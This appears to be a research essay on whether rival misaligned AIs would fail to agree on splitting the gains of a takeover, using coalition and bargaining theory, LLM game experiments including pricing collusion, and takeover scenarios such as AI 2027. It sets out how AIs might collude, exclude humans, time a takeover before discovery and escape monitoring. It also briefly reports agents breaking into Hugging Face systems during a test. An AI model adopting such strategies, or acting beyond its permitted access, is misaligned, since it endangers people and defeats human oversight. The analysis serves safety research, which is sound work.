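One can find these coalitions by starting with the smallest. A single ruler is stable. A pair is stable only if its members are exactly equal, because otherwise the stronger one removes the weaker. A group of three can be stable because unequal pairs are not, as long as nobody holds more than half of the power.

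Acemoglu and colleagues write about human politics, but the following example applies their test to AI, using invented numbers. Suppose AI A has a power of 5, AI B has 4 and humans, treated as one party, have 3. Any two of them together can remove the third.

| Pair | Power against the third party | What would happen next | Who should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 against 3 | A removes B | B |
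| A and humans | 8 against 4 | A removes the humans | Humans |
| B and humans | 7 against 5 | B removes the humans | Humans |

No pair forms, so all three survive. B would get 44% of the resources by pairing with A, compared with 33% in the group of three, but would not keep them for long. Humans are safe because B needs them as a counterweight to A.

If the two AIs instead have power 5 each and the humans have 1, neither AI can remove the other, so their alliance is stable and excludes the humans. The humans could help A defeat B, but A would then remove them as well.

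This result depends on A and B having exactly equal power. If A's power were 5.01 instead of 5, A could remove B once the humans were gone, so B should refuse to help, and the humans would survive even with a power of only 1. Relying on this would be unwise, because a real agent with 50.05% of the power could hardly be sure of winning.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider rules that require more than a simple majority, which roughly represents an advantage for defenders. Suppose a group needs more than 60% of the power to remove the others, and A, B and the humans have powers of 5, 4 and 3. A and B together have 75%, enough to remove the humans. A then has only 56% of the remaining power, too little to remove B, so the pair is stable and the humans have lost their protection. So if advanced AIs are hard to attack, B has less to fear from A and less need for the humans.

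Whether an alliance lasts can also depend on how many members it has. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when members have nearly equal power and a simple majority is enough, a ruling coalition can have only 1, 3, 7, 15 or certain larger numbers of members. A coalition of four cannot last, because three members can remove the fourth and then remain stable. Adding another AI to a stable group of three could therefore lead to one party being excluded. The excluded party need not be the weakest, since members in the model prefer the winning coalition with the least total power, where each gets a larger share.

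The economist Gordon Tullock expected such exclusions to continue until one person ruled alone, a prediction Acemoglu and colleagues discuss in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*. In the example with 5, 4 and 3, the process never starts, because each possible victim can see where it would lead. But this result assumes that promises are worthless and power stays fixed, and both assumptions may be false for AI agents.

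If A can bind itself never to remove B, the two AIs can safely exclude the humans and split the resources 56/44. If every party can make binding promises, including to humans, the two weaker parties, B and the humans, should instead join forces against A. B would get 57% and the humans 43%, and both shares are larger than they would get in a pair with A. The commitments that hurt humans most in this example are those that work between AIs but not between AIs and people, such as ones that rely on reading source code.

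Growth can upset the balance even if nobody can make a promise. Suppose both AIs grow at the same rate while human power stays at 3. Once the AIs' power has more than tripled, A holds more than half of the total and can remove both of the others. B can foresee this, and it would do better to remove A now with human help. Humans normally refuse such an offer because B would turn on them next, but that gives them little reason to refuse if A is going to remove them anyway. The balance can therefore collapse well before A has a majority.

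### Outbidding a deal

So far, each party's share has been determined by its power. If the parties can bargain over shares instead, an excluded party can try to rejoin the alliance by offering to accept a smaller share.

In the standard example, three players divide a gain of 1 by majority vote, so any two can impose whatever division they like. Two AIs and the humans, with powers of 5, 4 and 3, would be in this position if deals were binding for long enough to carry out.

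Suppose A and B agree on 50/50 and the humans get nothing. The humans can offer B 60% and keep 40%, which is better for both. A, now excluded, can offer the humans 50%, and B can then make an offer to A. This can go on forever. In any division, at least one player gets a positive share, so the other two could both gain by taking everything and splitting it between themselves. Game theorists use "the core" to mean the set of divisions that no group can improve on, and in this game the core is empty.

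An excluded party can always make an offer, but the others may not accept it. If B takes the 60%, A could then win over the humans with an offer of 50% and leave B with nothing, so B may prefer to keep the 50% it has. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, used this kind of reasoning in 1944 to single out the three divisions in which two players split everything equally. Under any other division, two players would both gain by switching to one of these three, while a switch from one of the three to another would benefit only one player. This gives some reason to expect an even split between two parties, but no way to predict which two.

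The procedure can also end the bidding early. In David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model, a random player proposes a division, and the game ends as soon as a majority accepts. With three players, the proposer needs only one other vote, so it offers one player what that player would expect from waiting. At a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer keeps 70%, its partner gets 30% and the third player gets nothing. The partner accepts at once because it might be left out of the next proposal. The core is still empty, but the game ends before the excluded player can make a counteroffer.

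AI agents that could make binding deals quickly would be closer to this second case. A and B would have a reason to sign before humans could make a counter-offer, or even knew there was anything to bid on. Bidding also works only if human support can still change who wins. If the powers were 5, 3 and 1, A would outweigh B and the humans combined, so no human offer to B would help either of them.

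## How current AI agents divide gains in experiments

Researchers have had language models play many of the games described so far. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a variant of the board game Diplomacy, was an early test that included bargaining problems. Most later experiments are simpler, with two or three agents playing for points or small sums. The agents can fail to agree, but they usually have no way to fight.

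### Taking turns

In the game Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice, but each has a different favourite. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used a ten-round version. If the choices match, the player whose favourite it is gets 10 points and the other gets 7; otherwise both get nothing. People often take turns getting their favourite, which would earn each player 85 points over the ten rounds.

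When its partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose its own favourite every time instead of taking turns, so they matched in only half of the rounds and GPT-4 scored 50. When the researchers asked it what its partner would do next, it predicted the pattern correctly from the fifth round on, but it did not use these predictions when making its own choices. The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the other player's choice before making its own.

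| First player | Second player | Rounds in which they matched | Rounds in which the first player chose its own favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Partner that alternates | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4, predicting first | Partner that alternates | 80% | 70% |
| GPT-4, predicting first | GPT-4 | 90% | 10% |
| GPT-4, predicting first | GPT-4, predicting first | 100% | 100% |

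Predicting the other player's move first led to more matches, but most of the gains went to the other player. Against an ordinary copy of GPT-4, the copy that predicted gave way in nine rounds out of ten. When they swapped places, it gave way every time and scored 70 to the ordinary copy's 100. This resembles the commitment race on a small scale, since the agent that thought about the other ended up accommodating it. When both copies predicted, they matched in every round, always on the first player's preferred option.

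The same prompt helped when GPT-4 played against people. In an experiment with 195 people, participants matched GPT-4's choice more often in this game when it predicted their move before choosing its own, and they scored about 0.7 points more per round.

Thinking about the other player can also backfire if both do it in the same way. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes pairs of agents that each expect the other to switch after a mismatch, so both stick to their choice and mismatch again. More kinds of pairs coordinated when they could remember more than the last round, and agents that adapted their depth of reasoning to their partner did better still.

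In the repeated Battle of the Sexes games of *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) had two copies of a small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, play for at least 200 rounds without talking. Near the end, they chose the same option as each other in all 20 runs, even with the model's usual reasoning switched off. Kang counted a match on either option as a success, so the result does not show whether the copies shared the better payoff or one of them always got it.

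### Finding the obvious option

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models for focal points. They began with questions from an earlier experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which people tried to pick the same answer as somebody else. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the popular answer often depended on culture. They tended to pick the most central option. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to people, they did as well as people or better.

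More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B often produced elaborate justifications and then resorted to an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled.

Players in those games did not care which answer they agreed on. The researchers' second test, the Bargaining Table, adds a conflict of interest and resembles the disc game that Isoni and colleagues used with people. Two players each assign every disc on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on a disc, the player they both chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Aharon and colleagues scored the models' choices against students' choices from an earlier study.

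| Model | Instructions | Model's average payoff | Human player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | Standard | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-20B | Be greedy | 25.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | Be cooperative | 29.9 | 18.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Standard | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Be greedy | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Be cooperative | 29.1 | 32.9 |

With standard instructions, the larger model earned no more than the smaller one, but the people paired with it earned 70% more because it got into fewer disputes over discs. Telling either model to be greedy lowered both players' payoffs. The students had made their choices years earlier, though, so the test cannot show whether they would have claimed more against such an accommodating partner.

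### Talking

Talking helped people a great deal in the disc game. It seems to help language models keep cooperating more than it helps them settle who gets the better outcome.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) studies pairs of agents playing 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one game without messages, the agents cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. They then retaliated out of step, with one returning to cooperation just as the other struck back. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17 but used the messages to resume cooperating together in round 18. These are single games chosen as illustrations, but they show how cooperation can collapse even though both agents would prefer to keep it.

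*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) compared the two kinds of game. Communication consistently helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to hurt in Battle of the Sexes. The evidence for the second result is weaker, because the researchers ran fewer of those games to save money and the outcomes varied a lot between models and between languages. Still, the result fits the earlier point that both agents can use a message to announce that they will take the larger share.

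### Demands and offers

The largest set of results comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the money, much as people do. In the Nash demand game, the same models demanded only 32–41%. Two players that each demanded 32% would leave 36% of the money unclaimed, and two that each demanded 41% would leave 18%. OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more.

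Sixteen of the models, mostly small ones, also played one another. Their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%, so two models' average demands would add up to more than 100% only if both were at the very top of that range. Demands in individual games could still have exceeded 100%, but these models seem more likely to waste part of a gain by asking for too little than to lose all of it by asking for too much.

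A model that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less in bargaining. This is some evidence that Fearon's distinction between enforcing a deal and agreeing on one applies to language models too, and that a test of one does not predict the other well.

Some models also punished defection so harshly that a dispute over shares could end cooperation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84% of the time after the other player had cooperated, but only 0.3% of the time after a defection. In experiments by Stastny and colleagues, agents following different norms mistook each other's moves for cheating. If a model that punishes like Gemini 3 Flash made that mistake, cooperation might never resume.

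Affonso's numbers warrant caution. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy, so differences between them and the smaller models may partly be due to the opponents they faced. The paper also reports 54,560 trials for one part of the study but only 51,906 overall.

### Trading when values are private

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. Players take turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in total, and either of the other two players can accept.

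Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to A and $0.90 to B, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If A gives B five blue chips for five green ones, A gains $1.50 and B gains $2.00. If A gets eight green chips instead, A gains $3.00 and B gains $0.50. If A gets three, A gains $0.50 and B gains $3.00. The players can create the same total gain of $3.50 at many prices, and neither knows how much of it the other is getting.

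In one experiment, 216 people played a set of games, and artificial agents then replayed the same games from the same starting positions. The people and GPT-4o achieved between 54% and 69% of the highest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42–45%, and the statistical agents 74–80%.

The people and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, a simple rule that may have served as a focal point, but other people often turned these offers down. The language models made generous offers, sometimes up to five chips for one, and proposed some trades that would leave them worse off. Other copies usually accepted, but the models often committed their chips early and could not take better trades later.

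The statistical agents asked for more than they gave, and the others often refused. After each response, the statistical agents updated their beliefs about how much the others valued their chips and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. They did well despite the refusals partly because they accepted any trade that left them better off. Tough proposals are less risky when the responder doesn't hold out for a larger share. If these agents had also refused small gains, hoping for better offers, they might have stalled as the states in Fearon's model do.

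Qian and colleagues never mixed different kinds of players in one group, so they could not see what happens when a generous model meets a demanding one. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) give some indication in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They had nine versions of language models and some simpler agents negotiate over items that the two sides valued differently. They then treated the choice of negotiator as a game and looked for its equilibria, in which nobody would gain by sending a different negotiator.

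OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of total gains and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Agents that concede easily can divide gains smoothly among themselves, but they give other developers a reason to send a tougher agent, as the flexible agents do in the study by Stastny and colleagues.

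### Colluding at other people's expense

In the experiments so far, nobody outside the game loses anything when the players gain. Pricing games are closer to AI agents cooperating against humans, because the sellers can act as a cartel.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested language models in a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The agents tended to cooperate rather than settle on the Nash equilibrium when their prompts covered several rounds and presented the game as one in which both could gain. According to the paper, these results depend on the models and prompts.

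Suppose two identical firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus their total output. In the equilibrium of a single round, each firm produces 1/3 and earns about 0.11, and the price is 1/3. If they cooperate by both cutting output to 1/4, the price rises to 1/2 and each earns 0.125. Equal cuts are an obvious deal because the firms are identical. But if one firm insisted on producing 70% of the reduced output, the other would earn only 0.075, less than it would by competing. So agents may collude easily when an equal division is obvious and still fail when one side wants more.

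Kang's study includes a market game in which two firms took turns running promotions. In each round, a firm can charge its regular price, run a promotion or start a price war. If the game lasted only one round, both firms would run promotions. Over repeated rounds, they can do better by taking turns, which leaves customers with fewer discounts. A firm that breaks the pattern faces a price war for two rounds.

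| How the model chose its action | Rounds near the end in which the pair followed the pattern |
|---|---|
| Directly | 0% |
| After predicting the other's next move | 0% |
| After inferring the other's strategy and simulating future rounds | 100% |

Predicting one move ahead was not enough to sustain turn-taking, because whether waiting is worthwhile depends on later rounds. The agents that planned further ahead kept to the arrangement, but they had not devised it. Kang described the pattern in the prompt and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. The experiment therefore shows that a small model with the right scaffolding can carry out a collusive division after someone else has done the harder work of choosing it.

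Kang also cites Fish and colleagues (2024) and Agrawal and colleagues (2025), who found collusion or prices above the competitive level among language-model agents. The results depended on whether the agents could communicate and on how their instructions were worded.

A collusive group with more than two potential members also has to decide whom to include, and there is less evidence about this decision. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) quotes a limitation stated in an earlier study, that experiments with only two or three agents cannot examine how coalitions form in larger groups. The players in Qian and colleagues' groups of three traded in pairs, so they never had to decide whether two of them should exclude the third.

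AI agents have also acted together outside such games. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and the independent evaluator METR investigated the incident in August 2026. However, the incident did not test how agents with different goals divide a gain.

### From games to real disputes

The people in Qian and colleagues' study kept what they gained and earned about $12 on average. A language model's payoff is usually just a number in its prompt. It loses nothing when talks fail, and its share doesn't affect what it can do next. Agents dividing the proceeds of a takeover would have far more at stake, which could make them more careful to avoid conflict or more willing to hold out for a larger share. Affonso cites evidence that the size of the stakes changes how much language models cooperate.

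Researchers also assign the goals in these games. A prompt can tell GPT-4o that blue chips are worth $0.90, but the model has no other reason to seek them, and its training may favor different behavior. Qian and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o concedes so much partly because developers train such models on cooperative conversations.

This is easier to see in the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, when nobody can punish a defection any more. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time before the last round but never in it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for Claude, but Claude may also not have reasoned that a last-round defection would go unpunished. If Claude was pursuing something other than points, its modest demands in the bargaining games are weak evidence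 of how it would bargain over something it had been trained to want. An AI with goals of its own might bargain much harder.

Many of these experiments also paired copies of one model, which may agree more easily than two rival AIs would because they share the same training. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinated considerably better than a mixed group. Perrault and Wilder's results suggest that copies may also care about each other's payoffs, which would give them less to dispute.

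Similarity can be a disadvantage when agents compete for something scarce, because agents that all reach for the same resource at the same moment can get less than agents that choose differently. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that stronger models can make the collective outcome worse when resources are limited, and connects this to earlier evidence that AI agents with similar training can converge on correlated strategies.

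Binding commitments could be the most dangerous part of a dispute between capable AIs, but none of the bargaining games described here focuses on them. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test how models reason about commitments, which would address the problem more directly.

The results also go out of date quickly. Qian and colleagues' language models are from 2024, and Akata and colleagues' are older. Affonso found large changes from one generation to the next. Cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so models from the same developer and roughly the same period can also behave very differently.

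## Whether disputes over shares would protect humans

If A and B could not agree on how to divide what they took from humans, they might never take it. For disputes over shares to protect humans in this way, six things would have to be true:

1. The AIs have different goals.
2. They could stably divide the gains in many ways.
3. Nothing leads them to settle on one of those ways.
4. They therefore stall, or fight each other.
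5. They do so while humans can still defend themselves.
6. Humans end up better off.

If each of these six claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be only a 26% chance that all six were true. The folk theorem supports the claim that many divisions are possible, at least among patient AIs that can enforce a deal, but the other five claims are more doubtful.

### How different the goals would have to be

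AIs with different goals can still both gain from acting together. Suppose humans will shut down two AIs unless they act together, in which case a fair coin decides which of them controls everything. If each values its own control at 1 and any other outcome at 0, acting together is worth 0.5 to each, while being shut down is worth 0. They would have no reason to act together only if their goals were exact opposites, with each valuing the other's control at −1. The coin toss would then be worth 0 to each, the same as being shut down.

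Yudkowsky relies on this point when he argues that superintelligent AIs could all get more by cooperating than by blocking each other, whatever their goals. He also doubts that current training methods could produce AIs with exactly opposite goals.

Some critics answer that AIs with long-term ambitions have nearly opposite goals, because only one of them can reshape the galaxy in its own way. Any alliance between them would then be temporary, and humans would be as good a partner as another AI. But this assumes that one AI must end up with everything, when two AIs could divide the galaxy and avoid a war.

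Some AIs might partly care about humans. One reply to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* predicts that these partly aligned AIs would form a coalition centred on human interests, and that the others would form a rival coalition out of necessity, like the Axis powers in the Second World War. Partly aligned AIs might also correct each other's faults. If two AIs both wanted to preserve humans, but one wanted to remove their capacity for pleasure and the other wanted to increase it, they could compromise by leaving humans as they are.

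This is a reason for hope, but it has little to do with disputes over shares. Humans would be safe because powerful AIs wanted them to be. This hope also depends on the AIs having different faults, and AIs with similar training might have the same ones.

### Whether anything would settle the shares

In takeover scenarios, the AIs tend to agree on their shares quickly. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, an American AI called Safer-4 is loyal to its developers and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 is loyal to nobody. Safer-4's side is more powerful, so it gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 would also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more.

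The AIs in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) follow a different rule. Two misaligned AIs get 50% and 25% of space, and an AI that serves the United States and its allies gets the remaining 25%. The misaligned AIs would probably lose a war, but they get three quarters of space because the other side has more to fear from fighting.

These two rules can lead to very different shares. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a war, the war would destroy 20% of the prize, and A would count the deaths as a further loss worth 30% of the prize. Dividing the prize by power gives A 70%. If A and B instead share equally what they gain by avoiding the war, A gets only 51%. A could insist on dividing by power, and B on sharing the gains equally. The rules are assumptions built into the scenarios, so the scenarios illustrate how AIs might agree but are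 not evidence that they would.

Yudkowsky's best-known example has the same gap. One AI designs a technology, and another has to check the design for humans. The designer commits to giving the checker half the universe if the design passes the check, and the checker accepts if it can verify that commitment. But the checker could commit to accepting no less than 60%, and the designer to offering no more than 10%.

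### A small share of a very large prize

Yudkowsky's argument is strong because the checker would gain enormously whether its share was 10% or 60%. Suppose an AI under human control can expect to use 0.01% of all resources for its own goal, while a joint takeover has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AIs with nothing if it fails. An AI that values every unit of resources equally then gains by joining if it expects a successful takeover to give it more than 0.02% of all resources. Twenty AIs with equal shares would get 5% each, which is 250 times that threshold.

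So almost any division would be better for all the AIs than continuing to work for humans, but they would still have to choose one. Two AIs could settle anywhere between 0.02/99.98 and 99.98/0.02, so a larger prize gives them more reason to agree and also more to argue about.

The risk of discovery would pressure the AIs to agree. In Fearon's war of attrition, two very patient agents who disputed shares of 0.7 and 0.3 held out for 50 periods on average. At a discount rate of 0.01, giving in is worth 30 today, so a 10% risk in each period that humans discover the plan and shut both AIs down would add 3 to the 0.4 that an agent already loses by waiting a period. The better deal is worth 40 more than the worse one, so each agent would have to give in at a rate of 8.5% per period (3.4/40) for the other to be willing to wait.

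The standoff would now last only about six periods if nobody discovered the plan. But 37% of the time, humans would discover it before either AI gave in. A dispute could therefore give humans substantial protection even if the AIs were in a hurry. This again assumes that neither AI gives in at once and that they cannot compromise, for example by tossing a coin.

### Acting first and dividing later

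The AIs could also postpone the dispute. *A Common-Sense Case* suggests that they might remove humans first and then build a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. Their dispute over the weights would then come too late to help humans.

Each AI has to trust the later division to some extent for this to work, but a large prize can make up for a lot of distrust. Suppose B thinks there is a 99% chance that A will betray it after the victory and leave it with nothing, and a 1% chance that A will give it a tenth of the prize. B then expects 0.1% of the prize if the takeover succeeds, which is five times the minimum in the example above.

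If B's goal instead has diminishing returns, with utility equal to the square root of its share, the same gamble is worth less than a sixth of what B gets by staying under human control. Distrust therefore deters an AI that is fairly easy to satisfy much more than one that always wants more. If betrayal were certain, as in the coalition examples where A was sure to remove B, no prize would be large enough to justify the gamble for either kind of AI.

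In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs first settle how to divide the gains. Misaligned American and Chinese AIs agree in 2028 to support each other's interests against humans. In 2029 they persuade both countries to replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1. Humans believe it will serve everyone, but in 2030 it kills almost all of them.

Commitment is also the main obstacle in the 2026 scenario. Its two misaligned AIs can rely on each other at first because neither could seize power alone. To make a lasting deal with the American AI, all three must design an enforcer and run it on most of the world's AI chips. Making enough suitable chips takes nearly a year, during which the deal could break down. AIs that insisted on a secure division before acting might therefore need human factories, and human consent, for some time.

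In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that rival AIs could build a joint successor. A weaker AI might be unable to check whether a stronger one was cheating on the design. Building and checking the successor would also take time, during which humans might become suspicious or develop a more capable model. An AI's values may also be so entangled with the rest of its network that nobody can easily copy them into another system. Gatlen guesses, from intuition, that there is a 90% chance that copying them would take an AI like the one in the scenario more than a year.

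As an alternative, Gatlen considers a lottery in which the loser is deleted. Suppose a war has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving the stronger one in control and a 10% chance of leaving the weaker one in control. A lottery that gave the stronger AI an 80% chance and the weaker one a 20% chance would double each AI's chance of winning. But each would need assurance that the loser would be deleted, and no stronger third party exists to provide it. They would also have to agree on the odds, because any lottery that gave the stronger AI between a 40% and a 90% chance would be at least as good for both as war.

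### Who gets to negotiate

Even if AIs have trouble reaching a deal, they may find it easier to reach one with each other than with humans. Yudkowsky argues that humans cannot reason reliably about the code of superintelligences, and so cannot take part in agreements between them. He expects 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

*A Common-Sense Case* makes a similar argument that does not depend on reading code. In its colonial analogy, a tribe offers to help one of two rival powers against the other. The powers meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. At those meetings, the power that received the offer uses it to win small concessions, and its rival gradually works out what the tribe is planning. The rival then makes that power a better offer, and the two divide the land between them.

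The example assumes that frequent contact leads to agreement, but talks also give each side more chances to bluff. History is more complicated than the example, too. According to the reply that predicted a pro-human coalition, colonial powers fought each other for territory while local peoples took sides, and the choice of ally seems to have mattered. The Cherokee, for instance, fared much better than the Pequot.

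But the same commenter does not claim that colonised peoples generally ended up better off. The colonial powers had different aims and disputed their shares, sometimes for generations, but most of the people whose land they wanted still lost it. If anything, the analogy weakens the protective argument more than its critics or supporters suggest, because it shows that real conflict between powerful groups can do little to protect the people they threaten.

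### Keeping AIs from reaching a deal

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that collusion among superintelligent systems is not inevitable. He thought collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, talk freely, meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is harder when there are many different systems with conflicting tasks, limited communication and no memory of earlier problems, and when a single defector can ruin the plan.

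In that last case, a plot is more likely to be reported when more systems take part and each decides independently. If each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, a plot among ten systems goes unreported 60% of the time, and one among twenty 36% of the time. If the twenty are copies that all make the same choice, it goes unreported 95% of the time.

Drexler meant this argument to show only that people could arrange AI systems so that they do not collude, and the systems he had in mind mainly answer questions. AIs that run companies or negotiate with each other every day would have many of the features that make collusion easier. Yudkowsky accepts that developers might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but asks what those AIs could do to protect the world before someone built stronger ones.

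Disputes over shares play almost no part in Drexler's argument. In his account, AIs fail to collude because they cannot make a plan or because one of them reveals it, and they may never discuss who gets what. Someone who wants AIs to watch each other therefore has more to gain from designing the arrangement well than from hoping the AIs will quarrel over shares.

### What humans could offer

An AI needs a reason to report a plot, and humans could provide one by offering it a safe share. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers offers to AIs that conspire against humans but have little chance of taking over. For a deal to work, the AI has to be able to understand it and stick to it. The AI also has to have some basic trust in humans and want something they can provide without giving up much or doing anything they find abhorrent.

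The smallest share that humans would have to offer an AI depends heavily on how likely a takeover is to succeed. The table shows this share for an AI that would get half of everything if the takeover succeeded and nothing if it failed.

| Chance that the takeover succeeds | Values every unit equally, trusts the offer fully | Values every unit equally, 50% sure humans will pay | Diminishing returns, trusts the offer fully | Diminishing returns, 50% sure humans will pay |
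|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |

(Diminishing returns again means that the AI's utility is the square root of its share.)

Humans would have to offer an AI much less in an early deal than in a late one, which fits the warning in *Making deals with early schemers* that AIs powerful enough to take over would probably refuse a deal. Diminishing returns reduce what humans would have to offer early even further. A comment on the same post calls the case for offering early deals extremely strong, because humans would give up so little of the future. It also suggests varying the training data between generations, so that a misaligned AI could not count on its successors to share its goals.

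Even disputes over shares that would not stop a takeover can help humans here. If an AI values every unit of the gains equally and expects a fight over the spoils to reduce its share from 50% to 25%, humans can win it over with half as much as they would otherwise have to offer. Rival AIs could promise it more in response, but their promise would be worth something only if the takeover succeeded and they then kept their word.

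Humans also have trouble making credible offers to AIs. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of what an AI can learn about its situation. So an AI may not be able to tell whether an offer is real or a test, or whether humans kept earlier promises. This gives developers a practical reason not to lie when negotiating with AIs.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more optimistic than earlier work about whether credible promises are possible. It recommends deals that humans can complete soon and in a way the AI can verify, so that the AI does not have to rely on long-term commitments. For example, an AI might reveal a flaw in a security system and immediately receive computing power for a project it cares about. For longer deals, a foundation could hold assets on the AI's behalf, ideally with trustees whom someone could sue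 for betraying the AI's interests. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further and propose letting AIs own property and make enforceable contracts.

None of this is established practice. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, experts disagree about what a deal with an AI would look like and whether the idea is worth considering.

Deals with humans also face two problems that Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* identifies as likely causes of war between humans and AIs. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so humans might offer too little. Capabilities can also grow suddenly, so an AI that accepts 1% today may be able to demand much more next year. Goldstein suggests measuring capabilities better and capping their growth. Both would help with the offers in the table, because the smallest share an AI would accept rises steeply with its chance of success.

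Humans might also keep a share because they are useful. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) draws on the economics of competition between governments. A ruler has less reason to plunder people who can move to a rival's territory, or whose future work is worth more than their present wealth. In Thompson's simple model, under fairly weak conditions, a superintelligence that wants to acquire resources does not take everything. Rivalry between AIs could therefore protect humans even if the AIs did not dispute their shares, but only while human work was worth more to an AI than the land and energy that humans use.

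### Delay and war

A stalled takeover gives humans time to discover the plan, make offers or build safer AIs. Whether the delay helps them depends on who is gaining strength. In the 2026 scenario, the misaligned AIs estimate that a takeover has only a 10% chance of success, and they make a deal because the American AI has more computing power and will soon overtake them. By contrast, in the ending of *AI 2027* where humans die, Consensus-1 waits unusually long because it becomes more powerful, and humans trust it more, every month. A dispute that delayed such a system without alerting anyone would postpone the disaster and might make it harder to prevent.

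Fighting is more dangerous for people nearby. In the 2026 scenario, the misaligned AIs encourage hostility between countries, help terrorists make biological weapons and gain control of drones and missiles. To enforce the peace deal, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months, and the economy falls into disarray.

A war between AIs might also lack some of the restraints that limit wars between people. Goldstein argues that these restraints depend on focal points, such as a shared understanding that neither side will attack the other's cities. An AI may have no civilians or cities, so it may see no benefit in such a rule. This applies even more to a war between two AIs, because neither would have civilians to protect. They might still spare people whose work or political support they needed, but each would have a reason to attack the people who ran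 the other's power stations and chip factories.

AIs also don't always need to agree before one of them harms humans. If A developed a weapon that could kill all humans but not destroy its rival B, it could use the weapon and keep competing with B. The rivalry might even give A a motive, because humans might side with B and they hold resources that B could otherwise seize.

A war between AIs could still turn out better for humans than an alliance against them. In the deadly ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs never fight each other, and almost everyone dies. If two AIs badly weakened each other in a war while humans kept control of enough weapons, factories and computing power, the surviving humans might be able to regain control of both AIs. Their chances would be best if the war came early, while the AIs were still too weak to do much damage.
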